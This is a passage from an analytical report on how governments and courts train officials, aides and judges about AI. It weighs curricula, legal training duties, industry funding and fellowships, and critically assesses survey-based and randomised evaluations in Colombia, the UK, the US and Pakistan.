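CEPEJ's curriculum mixes the two. Six of its ten case studies are about a court's own use of AI. In one, an AI system drafts a ruling that cites three precedents, two of which don't exist, and participants must design a procedure for checking citations. This is very close to what went wrong in New Jersey and Mississippi, and Wingate's rule of attaching a printout of each case would be a good answer. In another, a tool for bail decisions seems to recommend detention too often for certain groups, and judges look for possible causes of the bias. None of the ten involves a judge deciding whether one side's AI output is reliable enough to use as evidence, although evidence is one of the five parts of the AI programme.

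The sample questions for judges in CEPEJ's annex have the same gap. The European Judicial Training Network asks them at the start and end of its AI courses to see what has changed. Five of the 11 questions ask about opinions or habits, such as whether the judge uses generative AI. The other six are mostly about the law, data protection and definitions. A judge could answer all of them well without being able to tell a good test of an AI system from a bad one.

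UNESCO's modules deal largely with how courts can adopt AI responsibly, along with bias, human rights and ethical principles. Apolitical's four courses are mostly about adopting AI in government, and its audience seems to want that. Of the sign-ups Apolitical lists for six online event topics, about 79% were for the three on using AI tools, working faster and writing prompts, and only 9% were for the one on regulating AI. These figures are a poor guide to what regulators need, because the people signing up chose to join a platform about AI in government and most of them will never regulate a company. But organisers who follow demand will probably teach officials to use AI in their own work.

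None of these programmes' published sessions is devoted to testing a developer's claims. Teaching officials to use AI in office work is still worthwhile, because careless use caused the errors in the two withdrawn rulings. But it doesn't prepare them to read the audits that six AI companies have promised the White House.

### What the law requires

The US AI Training Act of 2022 requires the White House budget office to provide AI training for federal employees who buy technology or manage programmes. Its list of topics includes how AI works, how it can benefit the government, its risks to privacy and equal treatment, ways to reduce those risks, and future trends. As written, the list is better than most of the syllabuses above. The budget office has to update the training at least every two years, measure participation and collect feedback. Feedback measures reaction, the lowest of Kirkpatrick's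 levels, and the Act doesn't require anyone to test what the employees learned. It also doesn't cover members of Congress, their aides or judges.

In the EU, Article 4 of the AI Act originally required organisations that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The duty also covered courts and ministries that use AI systems, because they count as deployers. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with one that would require the Commission and national governments to encourage such training. Parliament and the Council then negotiated the wider amendment of the Act, the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, 2026. CEPEJ's curriculum, adopted a month earlier, gives only the original duty, so a court working out what it must provide should start from the amended text.

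Both the original duty and the Commission's proposal concern people who operate or use AI systems. Voting on AI rules doesn't make a member of the European Parliament a deployer. An organisation can therefore comply fully with a duty of this kind by teaching its staff to use a chatbot safely, which helps explain why so many courses teach that.

Article 20 of the Council of Europe's convention on AI comes closer to covering oversight. As quoted by CEPEJ, it calls for expert skills among the people responsible for identifying, assessing and reducing the risks of AI. But governments only have to "encourage and promote" these skills, so a country could comply by doing very little.

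The United Arab Emirates has required more than 54,000 federal employees to take Apolitical's introductory course, which covers the main benefits and risks of AI in the public sector.

### Company money and company speakers

The case for inviting companies is that they know things nobody else does. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* points out that many of the people who understand frontier AI best work for its developers, at salaries Congress can't match. These employees have also seen unreleased models. METR could estimate the pace of progress at Anthropic only because the company let METR's staff in. A professor who relies on published papers may be describing systems that are a year old. An aide who has met a developer's engineers can also call them with technical questions.

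The argument against having companies teach officials is that companies want particular laws. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that Nvidia has plenty of experts on chips but that its revenue strategy obviously biases its view of the rules for selling them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke at the main dinner of the 2026 boot camp, which was about how to keep the United States ahead in AI. The other speakers were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who also runs an AI company, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice.

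The boot camp's session on the role of business was more one-sided. Its speakers were a director at Google DeepMind, the head of AI policy at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Sarah Guo, an investor in AI companies. The moderator's job at Stanford HAI includes managing its research partnerships with industry. The description includes critical thinking about the consequences of AI, which these speakers may have provided, but nobody on the panel was there to argue for stricter rules on AI companies. Academics taught most of the other sessions.

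A course can be slanted even if its speakers say only true things. An investor can describe start-ups accurately to aides without explaining how a company might choose which test results to publish. Funders can also slant a course by influencing which subjects it includes. Google's charitable arm helps pay for Apolitical's campus, which presents AI largely as a way to make government more productive. There is no sign that Google dictated this, and governments that ask for such training also want more productivity.

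Stanford chooses its own programme, but industry groups also organise trips themselves. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) describes how a technology industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, where they met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies that want Congress to override state AI laws. Another group, whose members include lobbyists for OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, has paid for aides to tour AI companies in San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York and London, according to Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026).

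The evidence of slant here covers who paid, who spoke and what they lobby for, but not what the aides came to believe. Researchers could find out by asking aides about a disputed bill before and after a trip, and comparing their answers with those of aides who applied but didn't get a place.

Organisers could keep their access to companies and reduce the slant by publishing donors' names, pairing each company speaker with an informed critic, and asking companies to present a test that their model failed. CEPEJ wants a stronger safeguard for judges, with the judiciary supervising their training even where a ministry runs the courts' technology. Congress has no equivalent body to supervise courses for its staff.

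### Putting an expert in the office

A senator can bring in someone who already understands AI instead of teaching an aide about it. Kiri Wagstaff, a machine learning researcher who had spent 19 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, advised Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona in 2023 and 2024. She was one of six AI specialists whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) placed in the Senate that year. The others went to two Republican senators, two Democrats and the Banking Committee, according to Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023).

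Wagstaff (2026) recalls in *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* that she interviewed on August 15, got the offer three days later and flew to Washington on August 30. She analysed AI bills from a technical standpoint, developed ideas for new ones, met companies and federal agencies, and trained the office's staff to use AI. She told Oregon State University that she also attended hearings, and that her talks with the agencies helped to identify areas that needed more resources or new laws.

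The best-documented result is the Consumers LEARN AI Act, which Kelly and the Republican senator Mike Rounds introduced in July 2024. It would have created a national strategy and a public campaign to teach consumers what AI can and can't do. Wagstaff's *Artificial Intelligence Policy and Literacy Work* reports that four senators introduced a bill in May 2025 combining it with a similar one. Both bills are about public education rather than control of frontier models.

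An expert in the office has a large advantage over a course because the expert can correct a misunderstanding before it does harm, for example by reading a draft bill the day before a vote. An aide who attended a boot camp in August has to remember the right point in March and notice that it applies. The expert can also question a developer in a meeting, follow up on an evasive answer and explain to the senator why it was evasive.

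The disadvantages are that six fellows can't advise 535 members of Congress, and that their knowledge leaves with them after a year unless they stay on. Wagstaff reports that AAAS had 36 congressional fellows for about 90 openings, so offices want more experts than they can get. Some of the benefit also goes to universities. Serena Booth, who advised the Democrats on the Banking Committee, later became a professor at Brown, where she says the lessons of that year influence what she studies.

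Wagstaff is describing her own work, and she doesn't describe a vote or an amendment that her advice changed. She came away impressed by how hard congressional staff work and how much they want to get things right. Her list of what Congress did about AI in those two years includes research programmes and pilot projects but no regulation, so even an office with excellent advice may have had no bill to use it on.

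Placements also raise the problem of company money. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the funding for the AAAS programme, according to Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*, citing AAAS. Foundations, nonprofits and individual donors paid the rest. A slanted adviser might do more damage than a slanted lecturer, because an office relies on one adviser for a year and may have nobody able to check the advice. Charitable funders can have strong views too. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI, set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of Horizon fellows, who work on technology policy in Congress and federal agencies.

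Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, thinks such fellowships are broadly positive, but he asked Transformer why Congress borrows experts from the private sector when it could hire its own. Congress did employ its own experts from 1972 until the mid-1990s, in the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced some 750 reports for congressional committees under a politically balanced board of a dozen legislators. The Government Accountability Office now has a technology team of more than 100 people, which Kosar calls "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. The old office cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money, and the policy analyst Zach Graves thinks a modern version would cost closer to $100 million. That is a tiny share of federal spending, but few politicians want to argue for it because voters often assume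 that Congress already has too many staff.

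## Surveys of officials, including before and after courses

Organisers usually judge a course by before-and-after questionnaires. Governments and researchers have also surveyed officials who had taken no course, and those answers provide a baseline for training. In nearly all of these surveys, officials rate their own knowledge, and very few surveys test it.

### How many officials use AI

Estimates of how many officials use AI range from under a third to more than three quarters, depending largely on who answered. In UNESCO's late 2023 survey of its network of judges, prosecutors, lawyers and court staff, only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines on AI or provided training in it. *Use of AI tools in the Colombian Judiciary* (Gutiérrez and Peralta, 2025) compares UNESCO's results with those of a survey that Colombia's judicial council sent to all its staff.

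Other figures cover public servants in general. Blake's *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports* (2026) summarises what people said about AI before starting a course with InnovateUS, an American nonprofit that trains public workers. Apolitical (2026) collected replies from 26 countries through its AI Readiness Check, a free online questionnaire. ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) announces a ten-country survey by the research firm Public First.

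| Who answered | When | Replies | Share who had used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's judicial network | Late 2023 | 563 | 44% at work, half of them only once or about monthly |
| Colombian judicial staff | July 2024 | 3,152 | 29% for work |
| US public workers starting an InnovateUS course | June 2024 to May 2026 | 106,300 | 35% at work, and another 14% only privately |
| Public servants taking Apolitical's check | 2025 | Nearly 5,000 | 76% |
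| Public servants in ten countries | Published February 2026 | 3,335 | Over 70% |

AI use was spreading during this period, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the InnovateUS figures continue well after Apolitical's end. People who choose to take an AI readiness check are probably keener on AI than their colleagues, while a course for beginners attracts people who have never tried it. Google sponsored the ten-country survey, and its charitable arm supports the campus that hosts Apolitical's check. Google sells AI to governments, so it benefits if officials believe everyone else is already using it, though nothing suggests it altered the numbers.

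Few of these figures concern oversight. The most relevant may be Apolitical's finding that only 26% of "AI Implementers", the public servants who design and deliver AI systems in government, said they were familiar with frameworks for ethical AI. Among leaders, 70% said their organisations were running AI pilots or would within a year, but only 41% said they had a plan for buying AI systems.

### What officials think they know

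*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected members of county, municipal and township governments in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. Across the two surveys, 52% said they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI in their position, and 30% said they would. Most (57%) thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years, so they had little reason to study the subject.

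Many of them still had firm opinions. For example, 72% thought the country would benefit from regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. A person can want safe products without knowing how to test them. They were more hesitant about questions of fact, and about a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect international conflict or the chance of a war between great powers.

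Over one year, these officials' support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and AI was constantly in the news. If the officials had taken a course lasting that year, surveys before and after it would have shown a large rise in support for regulation even if the course had no effect.

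Judges and their staff also report that they know too little. In a 2024 survey of Brazil's courts, described by Gutiérrez and Peralta, 51.9% of respondents named lack of knowledge as a limitation on using generative AI, while 32.6% named distrust of its results. More than 95% thought training would be appropriate. But only about 9% of magistrates and 6% of staff replied, and people with no interest in AI may have ignored the questionnaire. In the more recent survey of US federal judges, most respondents knew of no training on offer, which suggests that many courts have yet to meet this demand. None of these surveys covers members of a national legislature.

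### Self-ratings and tests

In UNESCO's survey, 31% of respondents called themselves "expert" or "very familiar" with AI, but UNESCO had no way of knowing whether they were right. People compare themselves with their colleagues, so a judge who has used ChatGPT a dozen times may well claim expertise if others in the office have used it less.

The Colombian figures are a reason to doubt such self-ratings. Before their course, older judicial staff tended to rate themselves as less familiar with AI than younger staff did. Yet 10% of those aged 56 to 65 said they used AI every day at work, compared with 4% of those aged 26 to 35. One would expect a group with more daily users to rate itself as more familiar with AI, even though daily use isn't the same as knowledge.

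A survey could test knowledge with a few factual questions, such as whether an AI model with a two-hour time horizon can be trusted with any task that takes a person two hours. (It can't, because it fails about half the time on tasks of that length.) Researchers could then check whether the 30% of local officials who feel adequately informed score higher than the 52% who don't. If they scored no higher, self-ratings would be a poor guide to which officials need a course.

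### Fifty hours of training in Colombia

Between January and May 2024, the Universidad de los Andes taught an AI course to about 1,400 Colombian judges, magistrates and court staff. The participants, all volunteers, made up nearly 4% of the country's judicial workforce. The course lasted 50 hours, far longer than most of the courses for officials, with 35 hours of live classes on Zoom and 15 of independent work online.

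At the start, 1,391 students filled in a questionnaire, and 63% said they had little or no knowledge of AI, leaving 37% who reported at least moderate familiarity. At the end, 824 filled in another, and 85% reported at least moderate familiarity.

However, 567 fewer people answered the second questionnaire. Students didn't need to fill it in to get their certificate, and Gutiérrez and Peralta suggest that some were less willing to take part by then. The researchers could not match the two sets of answers, so they don't know how any individual's rating changed.

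Suppose nobody learned anything. Of the 1,391 people who answered first, 37%, or about 515, had more than minimal knowledge. If all 515 answered again, they would be about 62% of the 824 final respondents. Familiarity would seem to have risen from 37% to 62% only because less knowledgeable people had stopped answering. Drop-out alone can multiply a starting percentage here by at most 1.69, the number of first respondents divided by the number of final respondents (1,391 / 824).

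| Measure | Start | Most that drop-out alone could produce | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least moderate familiarity with AI | 37% | 62% | 85% |
| Used any AI tool for work | 34% | 57% | 56% |
| Used generative AI for work | 26% | 44% | 44% |

People dropping out can't explain the whole rise in familiarity. At the end, about 700 people (85% of 824) claimed at least moderate familiarity. At most 515 of them had claimed it at the start, so at least 185 must have raised their rating. If the people who dropped out were typical of the class, the number would be closer to 400.

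Drop-out alone, by contrast, could in principle explain the whole rise in AI use. But that would require every student who already used AI to answer again while only about 38% of the others did, which is unlikely. Gutiérrez and Peralta suggest that the course led a significant number of students to use AI at work for the first time, and they may be right, though their data can't rule out that drop-out explains much of the rise. A general spread of AI through the courts is a less likely explanation, since only 29% of the staff who answered the judicial council's survey that July said they used AI for work.

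Gutiérrez and Peralta also compare the two groups of respondents by age, gender and job, and conclude that they don't differ. This is reassuring for age and gender, but judges made up 19.0% of the first group and 23.7% of the second. Almost every student had answered the first questionnaire, so these percentages imply that about 74% of the judges answered again, compared with roughly 56% of everyone else. If judges were more likely to answer again, people who already knew something about AI may have been too. Asking students to put the same private code on both questionnaires would have been a simple way to match their answers without learning anyone's name.

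The measured gain may be too small, because students answered the first questionnaire after a teacher had introduced them to basic concepts, such as what an AI tool is. Some of them may have rated themselves higher than they would have before that introduction.

The answers about checking come closest to measuring judgement. The share of respondents who said they used a chatbot's answer without verifying or correcting it fell from 4% to 1%, and the share who said they did both rose by 11 percentage points. A course should teach this, especially since searching for case law was the most common use of chatbots, at 59%, and chatbots are known to invent cases. But 50 hours of teaching also made it very clear which answer the teachers wanted. The share who used the chatbot only to understand a subject, and then wrote their own text, fell by 8 percentage points. Some students may have moved from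 writing their own text to editing a chatbot's, and it isn't obvious that this leads to better rulings.

### One Big Thing 2023

The British government has published more thorough evaluations of One Big Thing, its yearly training programme for the whole civil service, though neither is about AI. The 2023 round taught data skills through a 90-minute online course, and civil servants were supposed to spend seven hours on the subject in total. The Cabinet Office's *Evaluating One Big Thing 2023* (2025) reports that 218,583 people answered the opening questionnaire, which was required to reach the training, but only 32,559 answered the voluntary one at the end.

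The evaluators analysed only people who had answered both surveys, so a change in who answered can't explain the results, as it might in Colombia. After they removed people who reported implausibly long training, 31,437 remained. The gains were tiny, averaging 0.13 points on a scale from 1 to 5, which is equivalent to one person in eight moving up a single step and nobody else changing. Participants' agreement that they knew how to use data effectively in their daily work rose most, from 3.83 to 4.04, and their agreement that data was relevant to their role rose least, from 4.12 to 4.18.

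Even this probably overstates what the typical participant gained. Of the people in the analysis, 64% had recorded at least seven hours of learning, compared with about 16% of everyone else who registered. Matching answers removes the false gain from comparing different people, but it can't show how the missing 86% of participants changed.

The evaluation also included a test with right and wrong answers, which is rare. The evaluators wrote 11 questions for the Government People Group, a Cabinet Office unit of 966 people who work mostly in personnel, policy and data. One question asked which kind of average is least affected by extreme values, and another what a strong positive correlation implies. The evaluators randomly divided the unit in two and invited one half to take the test before the programme and the other half near the end, so that people wouldn't score higher just because they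 had seen the questions before.

The average score was 6.26 before the training and 6.95 after, a gain of about 0.7 of a question. The difference was statistically significant, but it may not be due to the training. Random assignment made the two invited groups alike, but 48% of the first group took the test (190 people) and only 20% of the second did (96 people). Those 96 were probably keener than average, since 56% of them completed the core training, compared with 48% of the people who took the earlier test and 29% of the whole unit. The other 44% of the later group did not complete it, so if the entire difference came from the course's effect on those who did, they gained about 1.2 questions each.

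In the same questionnaire, the share who said they had made or suggested a decision based on data analysis in the past week rose from 45.8% to 59.4%. The hours people said they spent analysing data did not change significantly. To look for lasting interest, the Cabinet Office also checked whether more civil servants signed up for other data courses during or after the programme. It found no clear change, but weekly numbers varied so much that it could have missed a modest increase.

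The civil service had no comparison group because the programme reached everyone at once. The evaluators acknowledge this repeatedly, and their report is unusually frank for a government reporting on its own scheme.

### The 2024 and 2025 rounds

The 2024 round taught innovation, with an hour-long online "masterclass" that 161,152 civil servants completed. Its evaluation, the Cabinet Office's *Evaluating One Big Thing 2024* (2025), is more positive but has weaker evidence. It compares 151,869 answers from before the course with 60,404 from after it, but does not track individuals or test their knowledge.

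The most impressive result is a rise from 52% to 88% in the share who said they understood how to apply the stages of the innovation process, but the question changed between the two questionnaires. Beforehand, people said whether they knew how to apply the stages. Afterwards, those who had taken the masterclass said whether it had given them "a good understanding" of how to apply them. The later question is partly a review of the course, so people may agree out of politeness. On the three questions that kept the same wording, agreement rose by only 2 to 5 points. For instance, the share who said they clearly understood what innovation means went from 88% to 93%.

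The Cabinet Office found all four increases statistically significant. With samples this large, this shows only that the two groups of answers differ by more than chance would explain, not why they differ. Drop-out alone could have produced any of these increases, because even the 52% who said at the start that they could apply the process were about 79,000 people, more than everyone who answered at the end.

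Unlike most course evaluations, this one has some evidence of what people did differently. Teams submitted 2,411 accounts of small experiments at work. In one, the unit handling documents for the Covid inquiry raised its speed from 152 exhibits an hour to 392. The teams chose which experiments to submit and judged for themselves whether others could copy them, so the accounts show that some useful changes happened, but not how many the course caused.

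The 2025 round, which was about AI, ran from October 13, 2025 to February 13, 2026, according to the Civil Service's campaign page. The Cabinet Office does not appear to have published an evaluation by early December 2026. That delay is in line with earlier rounds, since the 2023 report came out more than a year after its round ended and the 2024 report about eight months after. When the AI round began, the UK Civil Service said that only 28% of civil servants felt confident using AI at work, so the evaluators will presumably report how that figure has changed. Early participation figures are available for the tax authority, where 13.2% of staff had completed the first part of the training, according to National Technology News' *HMRC puts over 25,000 staff through AI training*.

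### Public workers in the United States

InnovateUS has much more data on AI training than any of these programmes. Its first report, from October 2026, uses 106,300 answers collected before courses and 67,002 collected afterwards. Participants, especially beginners, said they had become better at imagining practical uses for AI. Blake notes that the report measures confidence and intended use, and that people chose whether to take part.

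The answers from before the courses may be more useful than the gains measured afterwards. Among people who did not use AI, 23% said they didn't know how, and 19% weren't sure they were allowed to. A course can help the first group, but the second mainly needs a clear rule from their employer, which costs much less.

New York State piloted the same training. Government Technology reports that 87% of participants had no earlier training and that overall confidence in using AI rose by 36%. This rise is hard to interpret without the starting level. If half of the participants were confident at first, a 36% rise could mean that 68% were confident at the end, or 86% if the state meant percentage points.

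Some evaluations ask about time saved instead. Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability* reports that 175 Pennsylvania state employees trained to use ChatGPT estimated that it saved them an average of 95 minutes on days when they used it. Experiments have found that such estimates can be badly wrong. AI may well save more time on drafting and summarising long documents than on the tiny tasks in some of those experiments, but confirming this would require timing the work.

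The same article, by two researchers who introduce the InnovateUS report, concedes that training alone doesn't show "whether learning turns into judgment". It also describes a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria who had never been taught about AI and used ChatGPT to help write a court report. The worker pasted in confidential details about the family and didn't notice that ChatGPT's text understated signs of danger. A course might have prevented this, although some people, like the intern in New Jersey, misuse AI even when the rules forbid it.

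### What a rise in confidence is worth

On Kirkpatrick's four levels, these evaluations mostly measure reaction and people's own opinions of their learning.

| Evaluation | Reaction | Learning | Behaviour | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian AI course | Not reported | Self-rated | Self-reported AI use and checking | No |
| One Big Thing 2023, main survey | Yes | Self-rated | Intentions only | No |
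| One Big Thing 2023, case study | No | Tested | Self-reported use of data | No |
| One Big Thing 2024 | Yes | Self-rated | Examples chosen by teams | Examples chosen by teams |
| InnovateUS courses | Not reported | Self-rated | Intentions only | No |

The only test in the table was about data, and 96 people took it after the training. None of the evaluations covered an oversight decision.

Confidence has some value of its own. A committee aide who feels out of her depth may say nothing when a company's lobbyist dismisses a question about testing, and a course that gets her to ask again has done some good. Low confidence can also keep people from using a tool that would help them. A rise in confidence after a course is reasonable evidence that participants feel more able to act, if the same people answered both times and nothing else had changed.

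A rise in officials' confidence after a course is not evidence that they know more. Suppose an official answers ten questions about AI before a course, gets six right and is 60% sure of each answer. Her Brier score, which measures accuracy and confidence together and is better when lower, is 0.24. After the course she is 80% sure of each answer. If she now gets eight right, her score improves to 0.16. If she still gets six right, it worsens to 0.28. A questionnaire that measures only her confidence would show the same improvement in both cases.

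Confidence can also fall when a course works. An official may start out believing that a high benchmark score is enough to judge a model. After learning about contamination and badly chosen comparison groups, she may judge models better but feel less sure of her ability to do so, which an evaluation based on self-ratings would count as a failure.

Better evaluations need not cost much. In January 2025, three months into the 2024 round, a Cabinet Office report recommended validated tests and suggested training some civil servants earlier than others, so that those still waiting could serve as a comparison group. Staggering the start is practical, because in 2023 the Government People Group began a month later than everyone else. With 10,000 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 0.03 standard deviations, small enough to detect very slight effects. The civil service would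 also have to get people who are waiting and people who have finished to take the test at similar rates, which it didn't manage with the 11 questions in 2023.

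## Trials of AI training for officials

Most evaluations of courses for officials have no comparison group and rely on what participants say about themselves. Three studies avoid at least one of these problems. In two, researchers randomly assigned Pakistani officials to different kinds of training. In the third, researchers randomised the order in which American intelligence analysts took the tests. All three teams recorded something that officials did, such as spending money, closing cases or telling real photographs from fakes.

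### Workshops for senior officials in Pakistan

Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024), in *AI Education as State Capacity*, randomly assigned elite Pakistani civil servants to workshops about AI. The training made officials more willing to adopt AI and led them to put more money into digitisation. The researchers also randomly exposed officials to what they call "AI fairness activism", which reduced both their willingness to adopt AI and the funding. Citizens used an online platform to rate the officials' efforts. Their ratings rose after the AI training, particularly for land disputes, and fell after the fairness activism.

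The researchers had registered a simpler trial three years earlier. In *Training Policymakers in AI*, Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2021) planned to divide 300 senior deputy ministers into three groups of 100. One group would learn how AI could benefit policy, another would learn about its potential harms, and the third would get no training. The workshops were due to run on November 9 and 10, 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. The researchers planned to measure officials' opinions of AI with a survey and their policy decisions from government records. Officials would also choose a book, and a lottery would decide whether their choice took effect, which would help to separate the effect of the training from officials' existing interest in it.

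These two accounts don't quite match. Under the registered plan, an official could hear about benefits or harms but not both. "Cross-randomizing", the term in the 2024 abstract, normally means assigning each treatment by a separate lottery, so that some officials get both and some get neither. The citizens' ratings are also missing from the registration. If researchers look at enough outcomes, some will change by chance, so an outcome chosen in advance is better evidence than one added later. The funding result is stronger in this respect because the plan included policy decisions, although it didn't mention digitisation.

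The abstract gives the direction of each effect but not its size. With 100 officials in each group, the margin of error would be about 0.28 standard deviations, so the trial could easily have missed a small effect.

The trial's main strength is that it kept tracking officials after they returned to work. A deputy minister might praise AI in a questionnaire to please the teacher, but is less likely to move part of a budget for that reason.

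### Persuading officials and improving their judgement

The workshops evidently changed what officials did. It is much less clear that they improved anyone's judgement, because the direction of the change depended on what the organisers chose to teach.

Random assignment makes this a problem for the optimistic reading. The groups were alike on average, so the best average level of spending on digitisation was the same for all of them. If the groups spent different amounts, at most one of them spent the right amount.

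The officials may have been responding sensibly to new information. An official has good reason to pay for software after learning that it can find conflicting land claims, or to hesitate after learning that an algorithm can discriminate. But a course that presents facts from only one side, even if they are all true, leaves officials with a lopsided sample of the evidence, and they may not realise it.

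To see what the researchers would have needed to measure, suppose officials review ten proposals for government software, five sound and five unsound.

| Workshop | Sound proposals funded | Unsound proposals funded | Total funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| AI's benefits | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| AI's harms | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| How to assess a proposal | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The workshops on benefits and harms change total funding without making officials any better at choosing between proposals. The workshop on assessing proposals improves their choices, but an evaluator who looked only at total funding would conclude that it had no effect. To detect better judgement, researchers have to know which proposals were sound and compare how officials treated sound and unsound ones.

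The citizens' ratings are the best hint that the AI training helped, since people with a land dispute can tell whether anyone is dealing with it. But citizens rated officials' efforts, and an enthusiastic official may work harder without choosing better systems. The concerns about fairness may also have been right even though ratings fell after the fairness activism, because discrimination may hurt a small group badly while hardly affecting the average rating.

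If a short workshop can move officials' budgets in whichever direction the teacher prefers, a course's funders and speakers matter a great deal.

### A chatbot for trial judges

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) ran a much larger trial, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow*. They built a chatbot called JudgeGPT with Pakistan's judiciary and offered it to trial judges across the country. It combines OpenAI's GPT-4 models with a search engine that covers 128,292 rulings and 943 statutes. When a judge asks a question, the search engine finds the ten most relevant passages, and the model uses them to write an answer with footnotes that the judge can open and check.

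About half of Pakistan's trial judges, 1,559 in all, volunteered.

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT for research, summaries and drafting, and checking its output |
| Access | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general |
| Comparison | 182 | No | Technology and law in general |

Both courses consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures on Zoom, with homework and a final project. Elliott Ash, one of the three researchers, taught both. The general course covered tools for legal research, the basics of machine learning and the biases of AI.

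This design separates the effect of training from the effect of access. The access group and the comparison group took the same course, but only the access group had JudgeGPT, so any difference between them should come from having it. The targeted group also had JudgeGPT but took a different course, so any difference between it and the access group should come from what the course taught. If the researchers had compared only trained judges who had the chatbot with untrained judges who didn't, they couldn't have told whether the training or the chatbot mattered.

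However, every group took a course, so the trial can't show what the general course achieved. This is a pity, because lessons on machine learning and bias are closer to what a judge needs to oversee AI than lessons on using one chatbot.

The groups are also less comparable than the table suggests, because the researchers divided only the later applicants among all three. Ash and Mehmood (2024) registered *Courts of Tomorrow* as a trial in which half of the judges would take the course some months before the other half. According to a design update that October, *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), the researchers had split the 979 judges who signed up by February into 487 who took the targeted course in the spring and 492 who took it in September. Another 580 judges then asked to join, and the researchers put 218 in the targeted group, 180 in the access group and 182 in the comparison group.

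Of the 1,197 judges in the targeted group, 979 could not have been assigned to either of the other groups. These judges had signed up earlier than everyone else. On average, they used online legal resources more and rated their confidence in legal research at about 6.7 out of 10, compared with 6.2 among the later volunteers. The cleanest comparisons are therefore among the 580 later volunteers.

### More use, and different use

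Targeted training greatly increased use of the chatbot. Forty weeks after getting access, judges in the targeted group had sent an average of more than 200 prompts each, compared with fewer than 50 in the access group. Mehmood and colleagues emphasise this fourfold difference. The gap in logins was smaller, at nearly 60 against about 20.

Some of this use was for assignments in the targeted course that required AI. Those assignments can't explain all of it, because the lectures lasted only three weeks and the gap kept widening afterwards. Use eventually fell, though. Judges logged in to 692 of the 1,326 JudgeGPT accounts in March 2025, and to 234 of 1,531 in May 2026.

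The survey results are weaker. Among the roughly 1,070 judges who answered a follow-up questionnaire, the share who said they used generative AI at least weekly was 13 percentage points higher in the targeted group than in the comparison group. Among the 580 later volunteers, the share was about 8 points higher in the targeted group and about 7 points higher in the access group than in the comparison group, but neither difference was statistically significant. Even in the comparison group, around 55% said they used generative AI at least weekly, presumably through products such as ChatGPT.

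Judges' support for using AI in their work rose by about 0.22 points on a four-point scale in both groups that had JudgeGPT. The course content did not affect this support, so access to the tool was apparently enough to raise it.

A language model sorted the judges' chat records by task. On average, about 40% of a judge's conversations included a general legal question, such as how two offences differ. Another 17% included a request to improve text the judge had already written, 15% a request to write something new, and 12% a request to find cases or statutes.

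Compared with general training, targeted training moved judges away from asking chatbots open legal questions and towards using them to improve and summarise texts. The course had warned that a chatbot is especially likely to invent things when asked an open question. Such answers are also harder to check, because a judge has to do the legal research herself to find out whether a general statement of law is correct, whereas she can compare an edited paragraph with her own draft in a minute.

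This is the trial's best evidence that training improved judgement, because the judges learned something about where the tool is unreliable and seem to have acted on it. But the researchers could observe the mix of tasks only for judges who used JudgeGPT, and the training affected how many did. The trial's registration also shows that they planned to include homework in the records, so if the course set exercises in summarising, some of the conversations about summarising may be coursework.

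The records also include judges' requests but not what the judges did with the answers. The errors in the New Jersey and Mississippi rulings got through because nobody checked the output in time, and the trial didn't measure whether judges checked the answers. Some requests were risky in themselves. In about 18% of an average judge's conversations, the judge handed much of the judging to the AI, for example by asking whether the accused in a smuggling case was entitled to bail. The Supreme Court of Pakistan had cautioned judges to verify JudgeGPT's references and leave decisions to humans.

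### The 6.3% rise in cases resolved

Courts with more trained judges resolved more cases. This finding is the most likely to interest a justice minister, but it is also the least certain of the main results.

Pakistan's published court statistics count cases by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues calculated the share of each district's judges who took the targeted course in spring 2024, which they call the district's exposure. They then compared how much the number of resolved cases changed in 2024 in districts with high and low exposure. They estimate that a district in which every judge took the course would resolve 9,239 more cases a year than one in which none did. At the median exposure of 20%, the increase would be 1,848 cases (0.2 × 9,239), or 6.3% of the average district's 29,201.

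This estimate can't separate the effects of training and access, because every judge counted as trained also had JudgeGPT. The statistics end in 2024, before the access and comparison groups started in 2025.

Exposure wasn't fully random either, because a lottery decided which volunteers took the course first but not how many judges in each district volunteered. Districts with many judges who are keen on technology will tend to have high exposure, and their courts might have become faster anyway. The researchers found no significant differences between high- and low-exposure districts before the trial, which is reassuring. They controlled for the number of judges and vacancies in each district, but not for the number of volunteers. Comparing districts with equal shares of volunteers would have been more convincing, because only the lottery would have determined how many went first.

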